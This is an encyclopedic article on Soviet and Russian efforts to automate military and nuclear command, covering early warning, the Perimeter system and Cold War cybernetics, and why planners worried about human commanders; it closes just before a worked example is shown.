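# Soviet and Russian attempts to automate military command, and why planners distrusted human commanders

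## What did the Soviet Union try to automate?

Starting in the late 1950s, the Soviet Union tried to automate parts of military command with computers. Its engineers and staff officers wanted machines that would calculate how battles would unfold, determine whether a missile attack had begun, transmit launch orders to the missiles and, in one design, issue the order to retaliate after the country's leaders were dead. Russia kept many of these systems after 1991 and has rebuilt much of what it kept.

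Western writers treat the subject as part of *command and control*, which covers the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. Soviet officers spoke of *troop control* (upravlenie voyskami) and treated it as a science with its own methods.

Authority ran from the party leadership (the General Secretary of the Communist Party and the few senior men around him) to the General Staff, the central planning and command body of the armed forces, and then to the separate services. The most important service for nuclear command is the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operates the land-based long-range missiles. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), writes that a top secret decision of the Council of Ministers founded it on 17 December 1959. At the end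 of 1960, only one of its divisions had a missile that could reach the United States, the R-7.

The national command authority is the group of political and military leaders who can authorise nuclear use. In Soviet times it probably consisted of the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Podvig thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone, but says there is no reliable information about exactly who had to take part.

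An intercontinental missile carries one or more nuclear warheads and takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could not have fired its first missiles within that time, because it kept their warheads in storage, and a special directorate of the defence ministry would have had to bring them out and fit them. In the second half of the 1960s, it began putting missiles in silos, hardened underground shafts from which they could be fired at short notice. The specialists now fitted the warhead once the missile was in place and handed the armed weapon over to its crew. Much of the remaining delay was in command, because people needed time to notice an attack, believe it, agree on an answer and pass it on.

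An enemy might also target those people directly with a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership and cut its communications before it can order retaliation. A country that fears such a strike can time its reply in three ways. Retaliation after ride-out means firing back with whatever survives once the attack is over. Launch from under attack means firing after the first nuclear explosions on home territory, while the attack continues. Launch on warning means firing on early-warning data alone, before any warhead has landed. Waiting longer lets leaders be surer that the attack is real, but their command system then has to survive more of it.

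### The five steps of command

Any act of command, from a battalion's attack to a nuclear strike, has five steps: learning what is happening, judging what it means, deciding what to do, transmitting the order, and carrying it out. Soviet designers tried to automate all five and made much more progress on some than on others.

For the first step, the Soviet Union built an early-warning system of satellites, radars and computers to detect missile launches and incoming warheads. Ryabikhin writes that the first complex went into service in August 1970, with two Dnepr radars, near Murmansk and Riga, and a command post near Moscow. Satellites with infrared sensors were added later to detect missiles soon after launch. The military formally accepted the satellite system, Oko, in December 1982.

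Computers also took over much of the judging, turning sensor data into an alarm with a threat level. Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples. According to Ryabikhin, the machine moves from one level to the next without input from the operator. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error and should go no further.

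Soviet designers generally left decisions to people. For conventional war, they wanted computers to do the arithmetic behind a commander's choice, such as the correlation of forces (a numerical comparison of the two sides' fighting strength), but the commander would still choose. For nuclear war, the equipment connected the leaders in a conference call and gave them terminals from which to send commands. The main exception was an early plan for Perimeter, the backup communication system that sends the launch order by command missile (a missile with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead). *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 volume edited by Podvig, says that under this plan leaders could switch Perimeter on in advance, and the command missiles would take off by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. The chapter adds that planners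 later rejected the idea and that by all indications nobody ever deployed it, though some Soviet witnesses disagree.

Transmission changed more than any other step. Ryabikhin writes that the first rocket units borrowed a rather simple control system from the artillery. Orders went out by ordinary military cable and radio, with codes that the receiving unit compared with a set from the General Staff. Later the Soviet Union built dedicated networks that could carry a coded order down the chain. In peacetime the links in this chain stay disconnected, and the leadership must issue a preliminary command to connect them before it can send a launch order. The preliminary command does not fire any missiles, which requires the separate, coded launch order. If the ordinary lines fail, command missiles can broadcast the launch order over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure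 and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

That broadcast also affects the fifth step. According to the same chapter, a missile in its silo could fire on the radio signal without any action by the duty crew at the regimental command post. Across the steps, the designers came closest to replacing the officers who relayed orders and the crews who carried them out. Most of the evidence suggests that the decision itself stayed with the handful of people who already made it.

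### Automated and automatic

Much of the later argument about these systems depends on the difference between two words that look alike in both English and Russian. In an *automated* system (avtomatizirovannyy), a machine gathers data, does calculations or transmits information, but a person still decides. Once someone has switched on an *automatic* system (avtomaticheskiy), it completes the action with no further human decision.

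A warehouse fire system is automated if a smoke detector rings a bell and lights up a map in the guard's room, and the guard decides whether to turn on the water. A sprinkler head that opens when the air around it reaches a certain temperature is automatic. A person chose to install the sprinkler and may be able to shut it off, but nobody has to agree that there is a fire before the water comes on.

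A single chain of command can include both automatic steps and human decisions. In September 1983 a Soviet computer wrongly reported an American missile launch. The alarm passed automatically to the next command centre and, Podvig thinks, all the way up to the General Staff, but people at every level still had to decide how to respond. Calling the whole system "automatic" would therefore be false, and a claim about automation is useful only if it is clear which step it covers.

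The choice of word is also weaker evidence in translation than it seems. Ryabikhin calls Perimeter "an automated complex", which by the strict definition leaves a person in charge of the decision. The popular name Dead Hand suggests the opposite, because it refers to an arrangement that allows retaliation without an order from living leaders. Many writers use Dead Hand as another name for Perimeter, but neither that name nor Ryabikhin's description proves how the equipment works.

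### Main dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1959 | The Council of Ministers creates the Strategic Rocket Forces | Ryabikhin |
| Second half of the 1960s | Missiles go into silos with their warheads fitted; a government commission recommends retaliation after ride-out | Podvig |
| 1967 | The Soviet Union decides to build a prototype early-warning complex | Ryabikhin |
| August 1970 | The first early-warning radars and their command post start work | Ryabikhin |
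| Early 1980s | The Soviet Union begins to move towards launch from under attack | Podvig |
| December 1982 | The Oko satellite system formally enters service | Podvig |
| September 1983 | Oko produces a false alarm of an American missile attack | Podvig |
| 1986 | Perimeter enters service, by the Russian defence ministry's date | Ryabikhin |
| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket sets off a Russian alarm | Podvig |
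| 2011 | The head of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirms that Perimeter exists and is on duty | Ryabikhin |
| December 2014 | A new national defence command centre opens, with a section for nuclear forces | Ryabikhin |
| June 2020 | Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data of a missile launch against it or its allies | Podvig |
| November 2024 | Russia widens that wording to a massive launch of "air and space attack means" | Podvig |

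### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of this history rests on official documents. Podvig calls the documentary evidence on accidents and false alarms "virtually nonexistent" and relies on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become known. The workings of the command system are harder to check, because nearly everything published about them comes originally from a few people.

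Valery Yarynich is the most important of them. A retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces, he published *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* in 2003. Podvig relies on it for the preliminary command, the leaders' conference call and the conditions under which a reserve command post may act. A reserve command post is a protected or mobile centre that can issue the launch order if the main ones are lost. Yarynich could explain procedure from experience, but his book is not a substitute for the regulations themselves, and its terms differ from Podvig's. Podvig uses "preliminary command" for what Yarynich describes as a combination of two separate commands, while Yarynich in one passage uses the term for an order that only raised the alert level.

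Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former missile launch officer, wrote *Global Zero Alert for Nuclear Forces* (1995). *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes this book as the most complete account of the Russian system then in the open literature. According to a note to the chapter, there is "almost no information" on the subject, and the chapter's sources are Blair's book, two pieces by Yarynich and a magazine article by Steven Zaloga. Later authors who agree with Blair and Yarynich may therefore be repeating their accounts rather than independently confirming them.

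David Hoffman, an American journalist, based *The Dead Hand* (2009) partly on his own interviews, including one in January 2006 with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer during the 1983 false alarm. The interview is good evidence of what Petrov saw and how he reasoned, but poor evidence of what the General Staff was doing at the time, since he was several levels below it.

A larger body of testimony comes from the Pentagon contractor BDM, whose staff interviewed Soviet officers, designers and analysts during and just after the Soviet collapse. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains these interviews. Some are transcripts of tapes, others come from notes, and a few are summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. Many subjects disliked the tape recorder, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several doubted that the Cold War was over. The interviewers tried to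 question each man separately from his colleagues but did not always succeed.

The witnesses also contradict one another, even when they worked together. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues that reports of a Soviet war scare in the early 1980s were a defector's falsifications and that nobody had considered war imminent. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev in those years, remembered long hours and more tension than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that one general said the Soviet Union had halted development of an automatic trigger for retaliation, while several other interviewees said it was deployed for use in a crisis. BDM's analysts defended interviews on the ground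 that archives rarely explain why someone made a decision. That is a fair point about motives, but a maintenance record could provide better evidence than interviews of whether a particular device was ever switched on.

The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who joined the Communist Party's central staff in 1974 to oversee the defence industry, are closer to records. Podvig describes them as "copies of official documents and notes taken at the time", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009). *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists twenty boxes at the Hoover Institution in California, including work diaries, negotiating directives and recorded interviews. Many of the papers date from the events, but they follow Kataev's career and so hold far more on building missiles and bargaining over them than on how officers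 would have fired them. Some items are hard to place, such as an undated note on mobile missiles that Podvig (2021) translated but could not find in the collection's guide. Kataev was also one of BDM's interviewees, so his papers and his testimony are not independent sources.

Another kind of source for the early years is the top secret edition of the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, in which senior officers argued with each other out of public view. The CIA obtained and translated many of the articles. *Soviet and Warsaw Pact Military Journals*, a list of these translations, includes an item on the founding of the secret edition alongside pieces on tank troops, defence and the slowness of battlefield intelligence. Because the officers wrote for colleagues rather than for foreigners or the public, the articles are strong evidence of what worried them and what they hoped computers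 would do, but they don't show that any proposed system was built.

Podvig brings most of this material together in his studies and labels his guesses. The studies also show that the basic picture remains unsettled. The 2001 chapter describes launch on warning as one of the main options in Soviet doctrine, with the launch order depending on a "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. In his 2025 paper, Podvig writes that launch on warning was not the primary option and that the leadership expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order.

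## Why did planners distrust human commanders?

Whether Soviet leaders meant to fire on warning or wait for explosions, their orders had to pass through people. Planners had at least five separate worries about the people in command, though these are often grouped together as a general Soviet distrust of human beings. Commanders might be too slow for a missile war. They might judge by habit where they needed to calculate. They might use nuclear weapons without permission, or be dead when the time came to give an order. The leaders at the top might also launch too soon under pressure.

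Fixing one weakness in human command can make another worse. A faster computer helps a slow staff but doesn't prevent officers from disobeying orders. A coded lock on a weapon can stop an officer from using it without orders, but it also prevents retaliation if everyone who knows the code is dead.

### Too slow for missile war

The clearest evidence about speed is a secret lecture that Major General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov wrote in 1968 for students at the General Staff Academy, the senior Soviet military college. An English translation appears in CIA's *USSR General Staff Academy Lectures* (1976). The two officers reduced the problem to an inequality:

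T(control) + T(action) ≤ T(critical)

The first term is the time a command needs to learn what is happening, process the information, decide, and send orders. The second is the time the forces need to carry out those orders. The third is the point after which the order no longer achieves its purpose because the situation has changed. For missiles under attack, that point is roughly when the enemy's warheads arrive.

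Anureyev and Khabarov then worked out how many minutes a retaliatory missile strike would leave for the control part. They assumed that a newer missile took three minutes to launch and an older one took 20. The American missiles in their table are the Polaris A-3, launched from submarines, and the Minuteman, launched from silos in the United States.

| Soviet missile and source of warning | Minutes left, Polaris attack | Minutes left, Minuteman attack |
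|---|---|---|
| Newer missile, radar warning | 12 | 14 |
| Newer missile, satellite warning | 17 | 30 |
| Older missile, radar warning | −5 | −3 |
| Older missile, satellite warning | 0 | 13 |

A negative number means the missile could not get away in time even if the decision were instant, so only a better missile or earlier warning would help. With the newer missile and radar warning, people would have had 12 to 14 minutes for everything from noticing the attack to transmitting the order. These were planning figures, since neither the radars nor the satellites were in service yet.

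The shortage of time mattered most to a country that wanted to fire before the enemy's warheads landed. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union considered this option in those years and rejected it. He also doubts that satellites would have had the "enormous effect" the lecturers hoped for. He thinks they could confirm an attack but not give leaders more time to decide, because the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward. Both views could be right if leaders would not have acted on satellite data alone, because the first alarm would then come earlier but the radar confirmation would come no sooner.

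### Judgement without calculation

In a land war, the lecturers worried more about planning mistakes and the volume of information staffs had to process. They thought massed nuclear weapons had made planning mistakes practically impossible to correct, although commanders in earlier wars had been able to recover from them. Each plan also required more and more information. By their estimate, the staff of an army had to process 300,000 characters a day, and the staff of a front (a wartime grouping of several armies) had to process a million, or about 700 a minute around the clock. In the peacetime military districts, staff officers spent up to 70 or 80 percent of their time on accounting, planning and record documents.

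Such a staff had little time to compare alternatives. Anureyev and Khabarov wanted commanders to choose the best of several versions of a plan, and they believed that the staff could compare them in time only with computers. Without computers, a commander would probably have to accept the one plan his officers had managed to work out and rely on experience for the rest.

The lecturers blamed the volume of work and the lack of time, a milder complaint than the charge that Soviet generals preferred habit to calculation. They told their students that a commander's decision "is always something more than the simple total of calculations", and they wanted mathematics combined with logic and intuition.

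The harsher view of unaided judgement has more to do with ideology. In *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context*, Kern (1981) describes a traditional Soviet belief that every operational problem has a "correct" solution and every decision an optimal method. He thinks this belief encouraged the move to automation. If there is one right answer, two competent commanders who choose differently cannot both be right, and a machine that always applies the same method seems safer than either. Kern was an American army captain who relied mainly on published Soviet writings in translation, so he is a better guide to official ideas than to how headquarters actually worked.

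### Nuclear use without permission

The two best-known cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, along with tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for use against forces on a battlefield. General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet troops there. One question was whether, if the Americans invaded, he could use the tactical weapons without asking Moscow.

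The party's ruling committee, the Presidium, discussed this on the night of 22 October. Its terse notes, in the Cold War International History Project's *Session of 22 23 Oct 1962* (2022), record the option of using tactical weapons but not yet strategic ones. They also record draft instructions for Pliyev's forces not to use atomic weapons at first. If the Americans landed, he could use the tactical weapons, but he had to wait for orders to use the strategic ones. Malinovsky, the defence minister, advised waiting until one in the morning, because otherwise "they" (presumably the Americans) would have grounds for using atomic weapons. The notes show that the leadership considered giving a field commander this power, but they do not show that it gave him the power.

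Five days later, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962) forbade General Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, to use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets or aircraft without orders from Moscow. Malinovsky asked him to confirm receipt.

The dispute is about what Pliyev was allowed to do before then. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Gribkov, a Soviet participant in the crisis, said that Moscow had authorised the use of nuclear weapons if American forces landed. His evidence was a draft order that Malinovsky had never signed. According to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, Gribkov and other participants also said that Malinovsky gave the permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba. An oral order leaves no written record, so the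 claim is hard to confirm or refute.

Other historians doubt this. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, argues that Pliyev never had authority to use the nuclear missiles, and that Moscow learned from the crisis how dangerous it was to delegate such power. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the unsigned draft to 8 September and concludes that Pliyev "probably" had no advance authority. Malinovsky's wording supports this view, though not decisively. He wrote that he "categorically" confirmed a prohibition, which suggests he thought one already existed.

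The National Security Archive considers it certain that the tactical units were also physically able to launch their warheads. Podvig writes that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. On 27 October, Moscow's control over these weapons therefore depended on a telegram and on a general obeying it.

That same night, an American task group forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It was one of four diesel submarines that had left Kola Bay on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Soviets usually kept warheads in storage as a precaution, but as Podvig explains, the navy handed nuclear torpedoes over to the crew when a ship sailed.

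The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only known public statement by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard the submarine. In the statement, a 1997 talk, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded when he came up and at first could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a commander in that position might have dived at once, believing he was under attack. He did not say that Savitsky ordered a nuclear launch, and he did not describe his own part.

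The more dramatic version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. He told Svetlana Savranskaya of the Archive in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

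Three members of B-59's crew also left accounts of the order, but neither they nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference. Descriptions of the order also differ. The Archive describes it in one place as a call to launch the torpedo and in another as a call to prepare it, and it describes one crew member's account of an order to assemble the torpedo as controversial. The witnesses agree well enough to make a frightening incident likely, but their accounts do not establish how close the torpedo came to being fired.

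B-59 shows that the danger was real, but it is poor evidence of why planners distrusted commanders. The submarine commanders tried to keep the incident secret for almost 40 years, and they left it out of the draft report they prepared for their superiors in Moscow in December 1962. Unless Moscow heard about it another way, it could not have influenced the planners. Malinovsky's telegram is better evidence, because it shows that the leadership was worried about its own commander at the time. Glaeser, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, sees a similar problem in both countries. Moving units from peacetime routine to field deployment weakened each leader's control, yet each believed the other still controlled his forces.

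Later designers took the possibility of disobedience seriously. Gennady Khromov recalled in a 2002 interview with Podvig that they wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff held "unlock" codes so that lower levels could not launch on their own authority. Neither source traces these measures to Cuba.

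### The party and its officers

The Communist Party feared independent officers long before it had nuclear weapons. Kern connects this fear with the party's origins as a revolutionary conspiracy. The party remained acutely sensitive to secrecy and to the threat an army could pose. It therefore kept several lines of control down to the lowest levels of the forces, and it had independent means of watching them in peace and war.

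The governing principle was *democratic centralism*, Lenin's rule that the decisions of higher bodies bind lower ones, but it was awkward to apply on a battlefield. Kern writes that the Soviets tried leadership by committee, found that it did not work in wartime and soon returned to individual commanders. Military authors then repeatedly had to explain why command by one man was compatible with communist ideals.

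Computers brought a new version of this problem, because officers with engineering training had less patience with ideology than the party would accept. The Main Political Administration, the party's organisation within the armed forces, responded by interpreting cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisations) in Marxist-Leninist terms. Kern adds that the Administration became more welcoming of the technology as its potential for control became clearer. This is the most direct evidence that automation appealed to the party as a way of supervising officers, although it is one American reader's interpretation of published texts.

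Centralisation made it harder for officers to act on their own. Colonel General Gornyy, whom Kern quotes, called for binding orders from above together with "initiative and creative activity locally". When these demands conflicted, superiors could blame an officer much more easily for acting without orders than for waiting. Kern discusses police-state control and the burden of ideology as part of what he calls the command "catastrophe" of 1941, the year Germany invaded.

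The same habit would have another drawback in a nuclear war, because the more tightly leaders in Moscow held authority, the less anyone else could do if those leaders could no longer send orders.

### Commanders who might be dead

The Soviet Union could retaliate after losing most of its missiles, but it would have struggled to do so after losing the few people who could order the rest to fire. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and still counted on them to destroy 80 targets in the United States. As he describes it, Soviet confidence in the surviving missiles depended on the command system still being able to transmit launch orders.

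A sudden strike could paralyse the arsenal even if every leader were quick, rational and loyal. Of the five worries, this one is the most firmly connected to an actual machine. Blair writes that Soviet designers conceived their backup system in the 1970s to prevent such paralysis. He based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and he says that American officials corroborated key details. Podvig describes several reserve command centres, many channels of communication and the Perimeter command missiles as answers to the same danger.

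### Leaders who might launch too soon

*The dead hand* (Smith, 2009) cites a report in *Wired* by the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter's real aim was to restrain an "overeager" Soviet leader during a crisis. The claim comes from two of the system's defenders, Valery Yarynich, the retired rocket-forces colonel, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a veteran of the Soviet rocket industry, who argued that guaranteed retaliation would cool the "hotheads".

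A leader who receives an alarm that may be false risks starting a nuclear war if he fires. If he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can respond, and nobody may be left to respond for him. With a backup that will retaliate after his death, a real attack would still be answered, so he can wait and see.

The argument can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real and *r* the chance that retaliation will follow even if he waits. Let *V* be how bad he thinks an unanswered attack would be, and *W* how bad he thinks it would be to start a war by mistake. He will prefer to launch at once if

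p × (1 − r) × V > (1 − p) × W

In a hypothetical case, he considers the two outcomes equally bad. If he gives the backup a 20 percent chance of working, he launches once he is more than about 56 percent sure that the attack is real. If he gives it a 90 percent chance, he waits until he is about 91 percent sure. If he thinks retaliation is certain, the left side falls to zero and he has no reason to hurry.

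So the logic is sound for a leader who would hurry only for fear that an attack will go unanswered. It does not restrain a leader who wants to fire first to destroy American missiles in their silos, because a guaranteed reply would not achieve that. The system could even make a reckless leader bolder, since he would expect his enemies to fear it too. Podvig thinks that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces. If he is right, Soviet leaders had little temptation to try one, at least by the time Perimeter existed.

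A larger problem is that the argument may overstate the pressure to launch quickly. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were not under "use them or lose them" pressure, because their mission was retaliation and the planners already expected to lose many missiles. The leadership could also send the preliminary command, which fires no missiles, and then wait for confirmation, so a nervous leader could act without doing anything irreversible. Perimeter supported this policy of waiting by making a later order more likely to get through, but the policy was older than the system.

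The argument also supports a reliable backup rather than an automatic one. Officers in a protected command post could reassure an anxious leader just as well, if he believed they would survive and act. A machine that decides for itself would reintroduce the danger of a false alarm elsewhere in the system. Blair could not estimate the risk of an accidental launch, but he thought it clearly rises in a crisis, which is when a worried leader would turn to the backup.

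The claim has little support as an account of why the system was built. Thompson's article appeared more than twenty years after the date the Russian defence ministry gives for Perimeter's entry into service. The Soviet documents that Podvig cites suggest a different purpose for automatic retaliation. In the 1980s, officials discussed activating it in a threatening period and telling the adversary that they had done so, presumably to deter Washington from a decapitation strike. The plan never won enough support. Restraining hotheads may have been a real benefit that some designers recognised, but no document from the period shows that it was the reason they built the system.

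### Was it distrust?

Soviet military writers of the 1960s would probably have rejected the word "distrust". In the CIA translation, Anureyev and Khabarov say the purpose of automation is "to expand the creative capabilities of commanders", and they insist that a computer does not replace the commander at any stage. They would allow fully automatic control only for weapons and equipment, such as a system that guides a missile or an interceptor aircraft to its target. For large formations, they considered the commander's logic, will and decisiveness the main factor.

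Some of this was official language. Gornyy used the same phrase about creative activity in a passage on obedience, and the lecturers had good reason to reassure an audience of senior officers. But they were speaking in secret, and they had a practical case. Officers who spent most of the day on paperwork would benefit from a machine that did it for them, and a trial in the Leningrad Military District had already saved staff time.

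The nuclear command chain also kept people in it, from the officers who passed on a warning to the leaders on the conference call. Podvig reports that the designers deliberately studied how many people should take part in the decision, which they would have had no reason to do if they simply wanted to remove human judgement. Requiring several people to agree does show some distrust, since each can stop the others, but it is distrust of one person acting alone.

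Physical conditions explain another part of the design. Podvig writes that control was centralised from the start because the first Soviet bombs were stored as components and needed specialist crews to assemble them. Soviet territory had no radar sites close to American missile fields, so warning came late however good the operators were. Launch orders were first carried over ordinary military lines, which designers had to improve on before retaliation after an attack could be credible. Planners would have wanted better radars and tougher radio links even if they had trusted their officers completely.

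### The American answer

The United States also had to plan for a war in which its leaders were dead or out of contact. It relied more on *predelegation*, giving subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost communication with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in force.

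Blair describes this as an American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people holding authority to launch. The conditions for launch were close to those he gives for the Soviet system, namely loss of contact with higher command and explosions on home territory. A senior American officer judged whether these conditions existed, while in Blair's account of the Soviet system sensors detected them and a small team was present to carry out mechanical procedures.

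The American method is also risky because it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and a commander who loses contact because of a technical failure might mistake the failure for an attack. Blair disliked both systems and wanted Washington to revoke any predelegated authority. He made the comparison in a short newspaper article and cited no documents for it, so it is better evidence of the general contrast than of the exact rules on either side.

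Podvig's later account makes the contrast less sharp. In the 1960s, Soviet planners assumed that in a crisis they would have time to send orders and, if necessary, delegate launch authority. Under the later system, the preliminary command gave at least one reserve command post conditional authority to issue a launch order, and nobody outside the system knows how much freedom its officers had. Soviet leaders therefore also delegated authority, but they did so during a crisis, whereas American commanders held theirs in advance. If the procedure worked as Podvig describes, an attack that killed the Soviet leaders before they had sent the preliminary command would have left the reserve post without permission to fire.

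## How did the armed forces try to put combat decisions on computers?

Soviet officers took their ideas for computerizing staff work from cybernetics, the science of control. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action, compares it with its goal and adjusts the next action. A gun crew uses feedback when it watches where a shell lands and corrects its aim. An army headquarters does much the same on a larger scale when it receives reports, issues orders and uses later reports to check whether the orders worked.

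### A condemned science

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the late 1940s, and the Soviet press soon attacked it. The historian Slava Gerovitch traces the campaign to May 1950 in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). The science editor of the *Literary Gazette* had seen a computer on the cover of *Time* magazine and mocked Americans' faith in "thinking machines". Gerovitch is sure that the editor had not read Wiener's book. Libraries then withdrew the book, so later critics mostly copied earlier ones. They accused cybernetics of reducing human thought to mechanical signalling and of serving Western aggression.

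In January 1950 the Soviet state set two top-secret programmes to compete at building a large computer for military calculations, and in 1954 it declared the Strela the winner. The military used seven Strelas for work on the hydrogen bomb, simulations of nuclear strikes and the design of missile defences. Engineers avoided suspect vocabulary, saying "storage" instead of "memory".

After Stalin died in 1953, scientists who had earned a reputation in weapons work began to answer the attacks on cybernetics. In August 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy*, which had printed some of those attacks, published a defence of cybernetics by three men from military computing. Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint it in *Анатолий Иванович Китов* under the names of Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov. According to Gerovitch, the three simply stated that cybernetics worked, without trying to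 reconcile it with official philosophy. In 1961 the Communist Party singled out cybernetics in its new programme as crucial to building communism.

By 1968 the General Staff Academy was teaching *military cybernetics* as the theoretical basis of automation. Anureyev and Khabarov, the lecturers who calculated how few minutes a missile attack would leave for command, divided the subject into theories of information (how to code, send and store messages), algorithms (how to turn a military problem into steps a machine can follow) and control systems (how to arrange people and equipment so that the whole system works) (*Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control*, CIA translation, 1976).

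### Kitov's network

Kitov was an engineer colonel and the scientific head of Computer Centre No. 1, which the defence ministry set up in 1954. In 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, about automated management, and then sent the party's Central Committee a longer plan that became known as the Red Book. V. P. Isaev, an engineer who worked under him, describes the plan in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. Kitov wanted to join all available computer centres, most of them military, into one national network. The defence ministry would maintain these "double-purpose" centres, which would solve problems for both the armed forces and the economy.

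The leadership rejected the plan. The party expelled Kitov, and by mid-June 1960 he had lost his post. Isaev stresses the tone of Kitov's report, which sharply criticised the ministry's leaders for the shortage and poor use of computers in the armed forces. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, adds that the military objected to mixing its work with civilian work. Both reasons could be true, since the ministry also stood to lose exclusive use of its machines.

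Most of the detail comes from Kitov's admirers. Isaev owed him his early promotions, and the volume by Shilov and Kitov is a centenary tribute whose editors want to restore "historical justice". Among other things, the editors dispute a claim by another scientist's son that his father co-wrote the Red Book. The admirers' sympathies are a bigger concern in their accounts of why officials rejected the plan than in their accounts of what it contained.

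### What staffs wanted to compute

Without a national network, the armed forces kept automating one headquarters at a time. Between 1962 and 1970, officers wrote in the secret edition of *Military Thought* about what they hoped to gain from automation. The CIA translated these articles in the 1970s, so the years given with their English titles show when they were translated.

The early articles proposed computers as only one remedy for slow staffs. In a 1962 article, *Formalized Combat Documents and the Prospects of Their Use*, Gladyshevskiy (1978) recommended standard forms so that staffs could draw up combat documents faster. In another article from that year, Khabarov (1978), who later lectured at the Academy, wanted secure telephones, cipher machines, facsimile equipment and sound recorders as well as computers.

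In the same year, Lieutenant Colonel Lisovskiy showed how much time a headquarters could save without new equipment. In CIA's *Reducing the Preparation Time of a Front (Army) Nuclear Strike* (1978), he examined the time between a commander's decision to fire a nuclear missile and the launch. Under the existing procedure, the front's rocket staff worked out a full command, encoded it and sent it to a missile brigade. The brigade decoded it and passed it to a battalion, which passed it to the launch battery. Each of the three staffs took about four minutes, and the battery did nothing until the full command arrived.

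Lisovskiy proposed sending a short signal ahead of the command, giving only the size of the warhead and the approximate range. The number 403, for example, would mean a 40-kiloton warhead and the third range band, around 110 kilometres. With this information, the battery could drive to its launch site and start work on the missile while the staffs finished calculating the target's coordinates. In his graph, the total time appears to fall from 46 minutes to 36. Batteries already on alert at their launch sites would gain only six or seven minutes. The ten-minute saving came entirely from people working at the same time, a principle Lisovskiy wanted to keep after computers arrived.

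The armed forces also used computers for more types of calculation, such as how much ammunition a front would need or how much radiation soldiers would absorb while crossing contaminated ground. General Kurochkin of the communications troops counted three types in a 1959 exercise and 106 in the academies' exercises of 1963. Computers were especially well suited to planning mobilisation. Khabarov wrote in 1968 that 30 officers needed two to two and a half months to work out one way of allocating a district's manpower. A computer could do it in eight to ten hours, so the staff could compare several versions.

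The General Staff wanted help with nuclear planning. Its chief, Marshal Zakharov, wrote in a 1970 article, translated in the CIA's *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment* (1975), that computers were already recommending targets for strategic nuclear forces, taking into account the enemy's likely countermeasures, and estimating the probable results of massed strikes. Research institutes were preparing about 300 more problems for computers, and one group of programs for planning the use of strategic forces contained about 200,000 instructions. Zakharov was promoting the programme, but his account is more believable because he also admitted its failures.

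### A correlation-of-forces calculation

Zakharov also wanted computers to calculate the correlation of forces (translated by the CIA as the "balance of forces") for a whole theatre of war and for each line of advance. The following example uses invented numbers and a simple scoring method.

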